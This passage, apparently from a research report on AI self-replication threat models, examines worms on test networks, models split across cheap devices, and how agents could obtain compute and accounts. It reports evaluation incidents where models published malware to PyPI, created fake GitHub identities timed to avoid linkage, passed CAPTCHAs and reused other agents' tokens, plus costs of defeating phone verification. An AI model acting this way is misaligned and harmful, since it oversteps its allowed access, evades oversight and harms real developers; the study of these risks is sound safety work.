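The researchers released the agent 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines that included Linux servers, Windows computers and internet-connected devices. On average, it gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62 per cent of the network. (The paper gives the share it exploited as 73.8 per cent, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70 per cent. The higher figure seems to be the share of discovered flaws that the agent exploited.) It also used published advisories to exploit three flaws disclosed after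 its model's training cutoff.

The worm gets its computing power from the machines it captures. Its model is small enough to run on one GPU, and the worm installs it on each captured machine that has one. Copies on weaker machines send their queries to a machine running the model. The worm has no account with a cloud company or a model developer, so neither can stop it by suspending an account.

The worm also pays no rent for its compute. Palisade puts the rent of a single A100 at $1 to $2 an hour, so a thousand rented copies of a small model would cost roughly $0.7 million to $1.5 million a month. An agent that rents has to earn that money and find a way to pay it. The worm doesn't have to do either, which removes the income component of ARA as well as the need to open an account.

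The 62 per cent figure comes from a network in which the researchers had planted a known weakness in every machine, so it is closer to an estimate of the share of vulnerable machines such a worm could take over than of the share of all machines in an ordinary company. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) says the experiment is stronger evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can stay hidden, and notes that defenders can still block its spread by patching, isolating machines and cancelling stolen credentials.

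Some of the simplifications made the worm weaker than it could have been. Guan and colleagues deliberately left out improvements that would have helped it hide and built in features to contain it, and a criminal would do neither. Still, the planted flaws probably matter more, because the worm has to get into a machine before it can hide there.

### Televisions and ovens

Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, asked whether a model could run on cheap household devices instead of GPU servers. GPU servers are fairly rare on the internet and usually have attentive owners, while household devices are common and often have neither security updates nor anyone monitoring them. The two Anthropic researchers ran several experiments, and combining the results can easily suggest a more complete demonstration than any single experiment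 provided.

In one test, a model with nine billion parameters had to get a language model running on unfamiliar hardware, and it succeeded on 8 of 9 types of machine. According to *Claude团队又搞事*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, the hardware included a small developer board, a Mac and a PC with a gaming GPU, and the model it installed was a different one of similar size. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that small models also got better at this kind of setup when earlier copies left notes for later ones, with success rising from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones.

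In another experiment, the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes, each of which cost about $55 and had too little memory to hold the model alone. The model ran at 0.39 tokens a second (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). At that speed, an agent that writes 500 tokens at each step would take 21 minutes per step. Thirty steps, about what some of the Fudan agents needed to copy themselves, would take nearly 11 hours. Zhou and Freeman expect a population of such agents to double only every few days.

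The replication experiment used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. In four of five trials, a single open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached every device. But GLM-5.2 was installing a much smaller model, with eight billion parameters, rather than copying itself. The Dispute Index explains that GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it. Switching off that server would therefore have stopped the process.

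A real replicator of this kind needs a model small enough to run on the devices and good enough to do what GLM-5.2 did. Zhou and Freeman found that models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when doing them in sequence. They roughly estimate that small models will catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Even then, such a model would only match GLM-5.2's performance against unsecured devices.

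Most of the criticism concerned this open access. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers had left the devices without a password, told the programs to spread, and used their own software to launch them. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote, in a post that Nolan quotes. His point about the instructions carries little weight against a test of ability, since METR's agents also worked on instructions. The missing password is a better objection, and Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) likewise describes the tests as simplified, with some security steps removed.

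But many insecure devices of this kind exist. Zhou and Freeman point to Kimwolf, a real network of hijacked devices that at its peak contained more than two million, mostly cheap TV boxes and routers. Ordinary malware broke into them without any AI. It remains an open question whether a small model could break in and then set itself up, in one unbroken process.

The same example shows how little computing power the devices would provide. At 15 boxes per copy, two million devices could run about 133,000 copies. According to 量子位, the researchers estimate that the copies' combined output would equal that of about 40 H100s. Five ordinary eight-GPU servers contain that many, and would rent for $100 to $160 an hour at the prices Palisade gives. An agent with one good customer account could therefore match the output of one of the largest known collections of hijacked TV boxes. The hijacked network's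 main advantage is that it would be much harder to switch off, but it would be poorly suited to tasks that require a lot of reasoning.

### Sellers that take cryptocurrency

Some marketplaces let people rent out spare machines for cryptocurrency. Customers don't need a payment card, so sellers lose one of the signals that providers use to spot fraud. Sellers may not ask for a name either.

The evidence for this route is poor, and much of the enthusiasm comes from people who have invested in it. Investors in a marketplace that runs on its own token gain if others believe that AI agents will soon need it, so their figures for privacy and capacity deserve some suspicion. A machine listed for rent may also be switched off, already taken, or too small to hold a useful model.

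Moltbunker, a project from early 2026, advertised a network on which agents could deploy and copy themselves with no central company to refuse them. In a forum discussion of self-replicating agents, one participant looked for signs that it worked and found no demonstration, hardly any followers, and a developer's website with almost nothing on it. Another, who had first drawn attention to the project, thought it was probably a scam but that a working version could plausibly appear within a year.

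Cryptocurrency may not be necessary. The person who reported renting 24 H100s without an identity check had found a lenient seller, so this route is a version of shopping around among providers. The agent still becomes a customer and has to earn the rent, and the seller can cut it off for non-payment or abuse. Paying in cryptocurrency makes a card dispute impossible but often leaves a permanent public record that investigators can follow.

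### Copying the files and leaving the weights

OpenClaw is open-source software for running personal AI agents. Each agent is distinguished by a handful of text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, that hold its instructions, character and memories. Everything else is free to download, and the model runs on its provider's servers. The agent therefore doesn't have to copy model weights, which for Qwen3.5-122B are more than two million times larger than the text files. To replicate, it only has to put those files on another computer and start the software.

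Forum users use the term "personality self-replicators" for agents that replicate but reach their model only through an API. AISI had already considered this form of replication in RepliBench. Such an agent needs no GPU, so GPU quotas for new customers don't limit it, and it can run on the cheapest server. Some hosting companies offer small servers for free.

This helps much more with the hardware problem than with the account problem. The copy needs a server from one company and an API key from another, and both normally require a signup. It may be able to use its owner's accounts instead. People who run these agents sometimes give them a card number or leave a browser logged in to a payment service, and a copy that uses its owner's API key doesn't need its own. But then all the copies depend on one customer, who can discover them by reading the bill and stop them by cancelling the key.

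Model developers can intervene too. One participant in the forum discussion warned that an agent could get round this by switching between companies or by running an open model on its own machine. Switching would require more accounts, and running an open model would require finding a GPU, which this kind of replication was supposed to avoid. Another participant replied that the first such agents would probably do limited harm, because they would depend on the few companies whose models were good enough for long tasks. Finding the agents would still be difficult, since those companies process tens of trillions of tokens a day and the agents would try to look like ordinary users.

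A prompt can spread with even less. In 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated a piece of text that copies itself between AI applications such as email assistants. An assistant that reads the text follows its instructions and passes it on using its owner's account, so no signup is needed. But the text can do only what each assistant has permission to do, and it has no machine of its own to run on when the assistant's maker blocks it. Palisade treats it as a different threat from a model that copies itself, which seems right.

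### Taking over somebody else's account

An agent that breaks into a company's server may find a cloud access key there. The key gives it access to the company's account, which already has a verified identity, a payment record and perhaps a large GPU quota. In AISI's July 2026 exercise, agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left instructions for, so a replicating agent might not have to steal access.

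METR's AWS tasks are fairly realistic for an agent that already has a working key and doesn't need to sign up, but they don't test whether it can find a key or keep it. In August 2025, GPT-5 could extract Azure credentials from a badly written server only with hints. Six months later, Opus 4.6 got a login from Palisade's flawed website in 35 of 36 runs, though both targets were built to be easy. Whether the agent keeps the key depends on the owner, who sees the bill and can revoke the key at any time. Temporary credentials would expire within hours unless the agent could renew them.

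### The size of the model

These routes suit small models much better than large ones. Qwen3.6-27B fits on a single A100, and a worm might find one on a careless company's network. Nolan writes that some frontier models may have more than five trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a model of that size takes up five terabytes, so a single copy would fill 63 H100s and leave no memory for running it. The GPUs would also need fast connections to one another, which means a data centre, where staff are responsible for knowing what is running.

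Small models are improving so quickly that this may not protect anyone for long. In Palisade's test, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded as often as GPT-5.4 in the runs that neither refused. An open model of that size could plausibly break into machines instead of opening accounts, at least where owners are careless. A stolen frontier model would be much harder to run on hijacked machines, and would probably have to rent hardware or take over the account of someone who does.

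## Whether current agents can open accounts by themselves

A model too large to run on hijacked machines has to take over a customer's account or open its own. The three views differ first on whether current agents can open one. Planned tests have produced little evidence on this, because evaluators' rules bar agents from signing up with real companies under false names. The most direct evidence comes from two accidents in 2026, when agents in hacking exercises reached real websites and opened accounts there without being told to.

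Both accidents involve Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to invited organisations. In both, the evaluators had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and nobody had given the model a mailbox, phone number or payment card to sign up with.

### An account on PyPI

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes why Mythos 5 needed an account on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. The model's task was to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Its prompt said it had no internet access, but the evaluators had misconfigured the test, so it did. The model found a document that told the company's developers to install a package that didn't exist on PyPI. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for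 the company's machines to install it.

The model needed an email address to register with PyPI, and a phone number to get an email address. It couldn't find a free phone number service it could use, so it tried to get money to pay for a number. Anthropic added in September that the model tried to use credentials for online payment processors and searched for cryptocurrency. When none of this worked, the model went back to email providers and found a free one that let it sign up and that PyPI had not blocked. It used that address to open the account and upload the package.

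Anthropic numbered the model's 1,881 actions, which makes this the best-documented signup by an AI agent so far.

| Actions | What the model did |
|---|---|
| 30 | Reached the internet |
| 60 to 69 | Decided to publish a malicious package |
| 85 to 300 | Tried many email providers |
| 300 to 560 | Looked for a phone number and, briefly, for money |
| 1395 to 1450 | Published the package, which real machines installed |
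| 1456 to 1560 | Collected login details and used them at a real company |
| 1685 to 1881 | Worked on a second malicious package until the session timed out |

The model took about 1,330 actions, or 70 per cent of the run, to get from the decision to the first publication of a package. Anthropic doesn't give the length of this particular run, only that the runs in all its incidents lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work. If the actions took about equally long throughout, this part of the run lasted between 7 and 24 hours. The search for an email address and a phone number up to action 560 would account for 2.5 to 8.6 of those hours, whereas a person who already has a mailbox can register in a few minutes.

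The phone check blocked the model, which never got a number and opened an account only because one email provider let it sign up without one. Lack of money also blocked it, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the model kept describing the internet as a simulation. It speculated that there might be a simulated text message service, and that a cryptocurrency payment processor might have a button for faking a payment. On a page run by the payment company Stripe, it entered a card number that developers use for testing. An agent that treated the internet as real would probably have wasted less time on pretend money, and might have found real money.

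PyPI's signup checks did not stop the model. The registration page had bot protection, which the model noticed at action 81 and briefly took as a sign that it was on the real internet. PyPI also blocks some email domains, but its blocklist didn't include the provider the model ended up using.

A check after signup limited the damage. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages. But the removal was a response to malicious code. PyPI wouldn't have had the same reason to act against an account that published something harmless, and a replicating agent that rents and pays for a server may look equally harmless to the server's owner.

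Anthropic's researchers also paused copies of the run at various points and questioned the model. At action 81, it said that registering a throwaway account was not itself the harmful step, and that it would abort if it met genuine-looking identity verification. In the run itself, the model was asked for a phone number and spent about 260 actions trying to satisfy the requirement. This doesn't strictly contradict its answer, since a phone code is a mild identity check, but a model can't be counted on to treat a verification page as a reason to stop.

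Another of Anthropic's incidents provides a rough comparison for the third view, that an agent does not need to open accounts. An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, broke into unrelated machines near its target and then used access tokens and passwords to get into their owners' cloud accounts. According to Anthropic's timeline, that stage took about 260 actions, a fifth of what Mythos 5 needed to get from its plan to a published package. Mythos 5 never got into any cloud accounts. However, these are single runs against very different targets, and the neighbouring machines may have been unusually weak.

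### Fake accounts on GitHub

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of its 43 runs in the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 exercise, which deliberately gave agents internet access. In the most serious run, the model tried to get malicious code into a GitHub project that it wrongly connected with its target. It needed a GitHub account to propose a change to the project.

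Claude Mythos 5 opened a GitHub account on its third attempt. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reproduces a summary that the model wrote for itself during the run, as agents do when a task involves more text than they can hold at once. According to this summary, GitHub instantly suspended the first two accounts. The model guessed that their email domain was the reason, but GitHub may have relied on other signals as well. The third account used a different address, and the model checked that GitHub had not suspended it. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model also disguised its connection to get past the signup checks.

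Providers often give little feedback when they refuse an applicant, but GitHub's suspensions were informative. GitHub suspended the accounts immediately both times, and both used the same kind of address, so the model drew a conclusion it could act on. If GitHub had waited a day, the model would have had far more possible causes to consider. Fast suspensions protect other users sooner, but they also make it easier for the applicant to work out why it was refused.

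The model's notes also include a description of how the third signup worked and a saved program for it, so a repeat would have taken much less effort. The model did open another account, which posed as a different person and endorsed the code (AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison 2026). The model planned to delay the endorsement by a few minutes so that the two accounts wouldn't look coordinated. This is a real case of an agent adjusting its behaviour to keep its accounts from being linked, although only by human readers. The model then had the first account publicly thank the second, which probably made them look more connected.

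On the morning of 28 July, three days after the first of these actions, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The team found the malicious proposal on GitHub and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Meanwhile, another GitHub user had publicly warned the project's maintainer, who refused the code. GitHub's staff did not discover the accounts.

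The third account got past GitHub's automatic checks, but a stranger who read the code and a security team at the other end of the connection stopped it. A replicating agent on its own machine would have no security team watching its traffic. It might also arouse less suspicion among strangers, since renting a server doesn't require persuading anyone to accept code.

### Six more providers and four CAPTCHAs

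AISI's exercise also included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which took unsanctioned actions in one of its 35 runs. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model got past four CAPTCHAs while registering accounts with six companies. The companies provide DNS, which turns website names into network addresses, or tunnelling, which makes a program on a private machine reachable from the internet.

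These signups have received much less attention than the fake GitHub identities, but they are more relevant to replication. An agent that runs copies of itself on scattered machines could use both kinds of service to keep the copies in touch. Signups at six companies in one run also suggest that success did not depend on one company's rules. However, companies like these often have free plans, and iTnews doesn't report that any of the six asked for a payment card.

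GPT-5.6 Sol passed four CAPTCHAs, a clear change from METR's 2023 pilot, when agents could read only text and would almost certainly have failed an image puzzle. It is not known how often GPT-5.6 Sol failed before it passed them.

Some agents used accounts that they hadn't opened. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI acknowledged a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol took GitHub tokens (strings that give a program access to an account) left by another agent and used them to try to recover accounts. If one agent in a group can sign up, the others may not have to, at least until the provider closes the shared account. Because agents can use accounts they didn't open, the number of runs in which an agent used an account doesn't measure how many signups succeeded.

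| Check | Where the agent met it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number | Email providers, before PyPI | Held, but another provider let the agent in |
| Payment | Phone number services, before PyPI | Held |
| Bot protection at signup | PyPI | Failed |
| Blocked email domains | PyPI | Failed for one email provider |
| Scan of uploaded software | PyPI | Removed the package after about an hour |
| Instant suspension | GitHub | Stopped two accounts, but not the third |
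| CAPTCHAs | DNS and tunnelling companies | Failed four times |

In the table, bot detection failed at PyPI, GitHub and several smaller companies, even though signup was incidental to what the models were trying to do. This is evidence against the simplest version of the view that signup is the hard part, which is that websites already detect bots well enough to keep agents out. The table is still consistent with a narrower version, because the checks that held required something scarce, either a phone number or money. The agent got round the phone check only by finding a company that didn't insist on it.

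Cloud providers ask for those scarce things more often than code hosts do. Even Hyperbolic, whose documented signup is short, requires a $5 deposit. The PyPI run suggests that Mythos 5 could have filled in the form and clicked the link in the email, but would have been stopped by the deposit.

### What two accidents can establish

Both cases came to light because an agent did something harmful. Anthropic found its incidents by searching first about 141,000 evaluation runs and then roughly 481 million transcripts for signs that a model had reached the internet, and then for serious misbehaviour. An agent that tried to open an account, failed and went back to its task would have harmed nobody, so this kind of search isn't designed to report it. The same applies to AISI's 122 runs. Nobody can therefore calculate a success rate from these incidents. According to Mythos 5's notes, GitHub accepted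 one of three accounts, but all three attempts were in a single run, and each was a response to the one before.

The selection makes agents look better at signup than they are, but other features of the incidents make them look worse. Nobody had built these agents to open accounts or asked them to. They worked out the steps during a difficult hacking task, with tools meant for that task. A developer who wanted an agent to open accounts could give it a better browser and notes from earlier attempts, and small changes in supporting software have made large differences in past replication tests.

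The agents were also unusually persistent, partly because of how the tests were set up. Constantin writes that AISI's instructions mistakenly told Mythos 5 that the intended route was off limits, which made the exercise very hard or impossible to solve within the rules. A model with an easier task might have given up on GitHub after the second suspension. AISI cautions that this explains only part of the behaviour, since agents acted in similar ways in some runs where they had what they needed. But a replicating agent would have just as strong a reason to keep trying, since it can't spread without a machine.

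The missing safeguards matter less than one might expect. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, its generally available model, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But those filters look for hacking, and an agent that opens a cloud account to run ordinary software may not trigger them. Someone who has stolen a model's weights can also run the model without the developer's filters.

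The largest gap in this evidence is that neither incident tested an agent against the checks that a GPU provider runs on new customers. PyPI and GitHub accounts are free, and a false one costs the company little until it is used for harm, so both companies can be lenient at signup and stricter later. A GPU provider can lose hundreds of dollars a day to a customer who doesn't pay, so it checks the customer's card, and AWS starts new accounts with no access to GPUs.

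A lenient check at one company can still weaken the checks at another. AWS now lets some new customers sign up with a GitHub login, so if GitHub doesn't catch false accounts, AWS has to catch them with its remaining checks, mainly the payment card and the GPU quota.

### Willing agents and simulated websites

AISI has since run larger tests of whether models would repeat this behaviour. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight recent models in 100 scenarios they had built. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra created fake identities, among other things, and carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Mythos 5 also carried out attacks, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never did in these scenarios.

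In all of this work, a language model simulated the internet. When the agent submitted a signup form, the simulating model invented the reply, so an account opened whenever that was plausible in the scenario. The results therefore measure agents' willingness to open accounts rather than their ability. They do show how much has changed since METR's pilot, when a GPT-4 agent said it could not create accounts. Current models' reluctance to sign up varies from one release to the next, so it is not a reliable obstacle.

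Such simulations could even mislead in a replication test. If the simulated provider never asks for a second document and never closes an account a week later, an agent's success rate will mostly reflect how well it fills in forms. To interpret a high score, readers would need to know who or what simulated the provider.

### Benchmarks of puzzles and web pages

Unlike the accidents, benchmarks can show how often agents fail. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo et al., 2025) tested people and web-browsing agents on 225 CAPTCHAs of 20 modern types. People solved 93.3 per cent, while the best agent, built on OpenAI's o3, solved 40 per cent.

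This large gap protected websites less than it seems to, because most sites let a visitor try again. At 40 per cent per puzzle, an agent with three independent tries would get through 78 per cent of the time. Real tries are not independent, because an agent that can't do one kind of sliding puzzle will probably fail the next one too, and a site may count each failure as a sign of automation. The o3 result is also more than a year old, and models have improved greatly since. GPT-5.6 Sol solved four CAPTCHAs, which suggests that puzzles no longer reliably stop the best agents, but without a count of failures this is weaker evidence than a new benchmark score would be.

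A CAPTCHA benchmark also leaves out most of what a signup page measures. Visitors see only the puzzle, but the site may use their connection and browser to determine whether to accept them before they solve it. An agent can therefore solve the puzzle correctly and still be refused.

Well-known benchmarks for web agents also avoid signup by design. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) built working copies of a shop, a forum, a code host and other sites, and ran the agents with accounts that were already logged in. *WebVoyager* (He and colleagues, 2024) used 15 live websites and left out sites that required a login or a CAPTCHA. These choices were practical, because a benchmark should give the same result each time and a live site's defences change from week to week. But they leave signup untested, as replication tests do. A high score on either benchmark is evidence that an agent can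 operate web pages once it has access, but doesn't show whether the site would have let it open an account.

### Signup that expects an agent

Some websites now let agents register openly, which changes the purpose of a signup check. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, let an agent create an account through a programming interface without filling in a form or solving a puzzle. The agent then had to send its owner a link, and the owner confirmed the connection by posting from an X account.

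Under an arrangement like this, the service checks who is responsible for a program instead of trying to tell people from programs. The agent's work becomes trivial, and the screening moves to the owner's account, which is only as trustworthy as the company that opened it. If cloud providers adopted the same design and tied each agent to a verified, paying customer, a well-behaved agent could rent a server in seconds. An agent without an owner, however skilled at filling in forms, would have to borrow a person's identity, fake one, or find a provider that still used the old form.

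## What fake accounts cost and how long they last

Criminals were opening fake accounts in bulk long before AI agents could fill in a signup form, so researchers know much more about what it costs to get past signup checks than about how well agents can do it. Supplying a verified account saves the agent very little work if anyone can buy one for a few cents and keep it for a year. But if accounts are shut down within days, the agent must keep replacing them, and a test that supplies one lasting account leaves out most of that work.

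### The price of a phone check

The best current figures are for phone verification. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks what sellers charge for passing one text-message check on more than 500 platforms and in almost every country. According to its *Methodology*, the researchers identified 17 sellers and ranked them by web traffic. They collect prices automatically from a few of the largest and weight each average by the number of verifications on offer.

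The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published in December 2025, gives average prices for the year to July 2025.

| Country of the phone number | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

Prices vary less by platform than by country. Worldwide averages range from 8 cents for Meta and Shopify to $1.02 for WhatsApp. Amazon's average is 12 cents, probably for shopping accounts, since the index lists AWS separately. Sellers also offer verifications for AWS and OpenAI.

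Jon Roozenbeek, who co-leads the project, calls the costs "absolutely trivial" in an article in The Jerusalem Post. He is clearly right for an agent that can pay for GPUs. A thousand American phone verifications cost $260, while renting a thousand A100s costs roughly $0.7 million to $1.5 million a month. Even at Japanese prices, the verifications would add less than 1 per cent to the first month's rent. The costs do matter to an agent with no money, such as Mythos 5 when it couldn't pay for a phone number.

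A verified account costs more than the listed price because some verifications fail. When the Cambridge team tried to verify American Facebook accounts, it succeeded 21 per cent of the time with one large seller and over 90 per cent with another. At 26 cents per attempt, each success would cost about $1.24 with the first seller and 29 cents with the second. The researchers attributed much of the gap to virtual phone numbers, which many platforms now block.

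The team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules. Such rules evidently work, since a Japanese verification costs 19 times as much as an American one. But they protect a provider only if it refuses numbers from countries where verifications are cheaper. When Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, sellers suspended Russian numbers in September 2025 but kept selling numbers from other countries.

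The index has no price for a working payment card or a GPU quota, so it covers only part of what an agent would need to rent a GPU.

### Ten years of cheap accounts

Older studies recorded both the price of whole accounts and how long they lasted. For *Dialing back abuse on phone verified accounts*, Thomas, Latskiv and colleagues (2014) bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts over ten months and examined a random sample of 300,000 that Google had disabled for abuse. Sellers charged $85 to $500 per thousand, or 8.5 to 50 cents each. They report that every account in their first batch worked on delivery, and that Google had disabled 68 per cent of them within a month. If Google disabled cheap and expensive accounts at the same rate, each account that lasted the month cost between 27 cents and $1.56.

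The study also recorded a 30 to 40 per cent fall in the price of these accounts after sellers found a plentiful source of free internet phone numbers. The price rose again after Google restricted those numbers in January. One phone company had supplied the numbers for 80 per cent of the accounts before the change, but only 12 per cent of a new batch that the researchers bought in April. Google's restriction therefore had an effect, but sellers could still deliver almost 2,500 accounts three months later.

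This supports the argument that the difficulty of signing up changes over time, but the amounts involved were a few cents per account. The price doesn't seem to have risen much since. *Your Code is 0000* (2023), a study of disposable phone numbers, found that messages sent to these numbers for creating fake accounts had grown from thousands a year in 2018 to millions.

Even these prices can overstate the cost, because one phone number may verify several accounts. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) calculate the size of this overestimate in *Identity Amortization*. Suppose a phone number costs K and each account has other costs c that can't be shared. The cost per account is K + c if every account has its own number, and K/m + c if m accounts share one, where m is the most a number can verify. If a number costs 20 cents and verifies five accounts, and the other costs are 5 cents per account,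 sharing lowers the cost per account from 25 cents to 9. An estimate that ignores sharing would then be 2.8 times the actual cost. Using published phone-verification prices, they find that such estimates are 1.6 to 4.3 times the actual cost.

By the same formula, if each account also needs its own $5 deposit, as at Hyperbolic, sharing a phone number lowers the cost per account only from $5.25 to $5.09. A provider that wants to make accounts expensive should therefore focus on costs that accounts can't share. It can also cap the number of accounts per phone number, which doesn't affect an honest customer with one account. The model doesn't include the risk that a shared number links the accounts.

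### 130,000 accounts without a capable agent

The PurpleUrchin campaign used automated scripts to open free accounts with cloud and code-hosting companies, then mined cryptocurrency on the computing time that came with them. Sysdig, a cloud security company, found it in 2022. Morin counted more than 30 accounts at GitHub, 2,000 at the application host Heroku, and 900 at Buddy, a service for building and testing software (*The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions*, 2022).

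Unit 42 is a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. Its *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, which draws on more than 250 gigabytes of the operation's own data, puts the total far higher, at more than 130,000 accounts, 100,723 of them at Heroku. At the peak, in November 2022, the scripts were opening three to five GitHub accounts a minute. Sysdig's count a few weeks earlier had found only about one account in 45, so counting the accounts that outsiders can see can badly underestimate the size of such operations.

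As far as either team reports, no language model was involved. GitHub asked for a CAPTCHA and an emailed code, and ordinary software got past both. A few months later, METR's agents often failed to create accounts, but more because they were clumsy than because the checks were strong. An agent that can write software doesn't have to work through each form itself, and Mythos 5 saved a program for repeating its GitHub signup. But people built PurpleUrchin's scripts and, according to Unit 42, kept refining them, so an agent would also have to maintain its own.

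Each account yielded very little. A free GitHub account provided a machine with two processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory for 2,000 minutes a month, or about 33 hours. Morin estimates that the operators needed several thousand accounts to earn $137, and that the same computing would have cost a paying customer about $103,000, or roughly $750 for each dollar earned. A later article from the Cloud Security Alliance puts the ratio for the same campaign at $53 to $1, so the figure depends heavily on what one counts. At either ratio, the operators could make a profit only because somebody else paid for the machines.

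Free accounts are even less useful for replication than for mining coins. Qwen3.5-122B, the model that most of Palisade's agents copied, has about 119 gigabytes of weights. Holding them would take 15 of these free machines, with no memory left over to run the model, and none of the machines has a GPU. Since each account lasts 33 hours a month, keeping 15 machines on all the time would use up about 330 accounts a month, and the single copy they held would be too slow to be of much use.

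One of these machines could be enough for an agent that copies only its text files, but the agent would still need 22 accounts a month to keep one copy running.

The PurpleUrchin operators had some accounts on paid services, where they used computing without ever paying, probably by giving fake or stolen card details. One of the largest unpaid balances Unit 42 found was $190, although its researchers suspect others were much larger. At Palisade's prices, $190 rents an A100 for four to eight days. A customer who never pays could therefore get a useful amount of GPU time, if the provider let new customers rent GPUs.

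Mining can also earn money over time. *Robbery on DevOps* (2022), an academic study of illicit mining on 23 platforms that build and test code, found 1,974 cases between 2014 and 2021, involving 607 GitHub accounts, and estimated the revenue at about $20,000 a month. That would rent 14 to 27 A100s continuously. But an agent with that income would still need a paid account to rent them, and signing up for one is harder than signing up for a free account.

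Nobody seems to have published a clear account of how PurpleUrchin ended. Heroku withdrew its free plans in November 2022 and blamed the effort of managing fraud and abuse. A Sysdig researcher quoted by TechTarget expected other companies to start charging or remove their free tiers. Either change removes the free computing that the fake accounts were created to get, so it works without catching anyone. AWS's zero GPU quota and Hyperbolic's deposit already have much the same effect for GPUs.

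### Large numbers of accounts at a paid service

Free services are the easiest target, but paid services have reportedly been targeted too. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training, an average of about 670 per account. One reseller of access ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them.

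This is probably the best evidence that a large number of fake accounts can stay open at a company that is looking for them. It is also the closest precedent for agents that reach their model through an API. But the accused companies have money and staff, and could afford to hire specialists in getting access. The case also supports the other side, because Anthropic traced the campaigns partly through what the accounts had in common. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent traffic in coordinated patterns.

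According to InternetUA's *Microsoft і Японія викрили мережу кіберзлочинців* (2026), Microsoft blocked a similar number of accounts, more than 20,000, in October 2026 in a case that involved a market in stolen and fraudulently opened accounts. A provider can remove this many accounts in one operation, but the investigation behind this one had begun in late 2025.

### Days or weeks at a large cloud company

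There is little evidence on how long fraudulent cloud accounts last, and the most useful case concerns network addresses rather than accounts. *Infrastructure Laundering*, a January 2025 report by the security company Silent Push, describes a hosting network for scam websites that had rented more than 1,200 addresses from Amazon and nearly 200 from Microsoft. Most lasted no more than a few weeks, and some lasted only days. The network kept acquiring new ones, and in December 2024 Amazon and Microsoft still owned nearly 40 per cent of the addresses it used.

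Silent Push thinks the network got the addresses through stolen or fraudulent accounts, but outsiders can't see how many accounts there were. One account can hold several addresses, so an address may disappear while its account stays open, or one suspension may remove many addresses at once. The websites were also public and easy to report, so an agent that drew less attention might last longer, at least until the first bill came due.

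That bill matters to the provider. Amazon said in a statement reported by Krebs on Security (2025) that it had suspended all the known accounts, and that the people behind them used fraudulent methods to get infrastructure they never pay for. Social media companies lose less to a fake account and seem to act more slowly. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) examined 38,000 accounts offered for sale and found that platforms had acted on only 19.7 per cent of those it identified as fraudulent. Survival rates for fake social media accounts are therefore a poor guide to how long fake accounts used to rent GPUs will last.

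The cost of replacing short-lived accounts depends on how many the agent needs. In a steady state, the number of live accounts equals the number opened each day multiplied by their average life in days. The table applies this to an agent that keeps 1,000 accounts live, with one American phone verification for each new account.

| Average life of an account | New accounts needed per day | Phone checks per day |
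|---|---|---|
| One hour | 24,000 | $6,240 |
| One day | 1,000 | $260 |
| Two weeks | 71 | $19 |
| Three months | 11 | $3 |

If accounts last two weeks, roughly what Silent Push saw, replacing them would take 71 new accounts a day. PurpleUrchin's scripts at their peak rate could have opened that many in less than half an hour, and could have kept up even if accounts lasted only a day. But those were free accounts. Each of the 71 new accounts would need a working payment method and permission to use GPUs, and neither PurpleUrchin nor the scam network shows that anyone can get those in such numbers.

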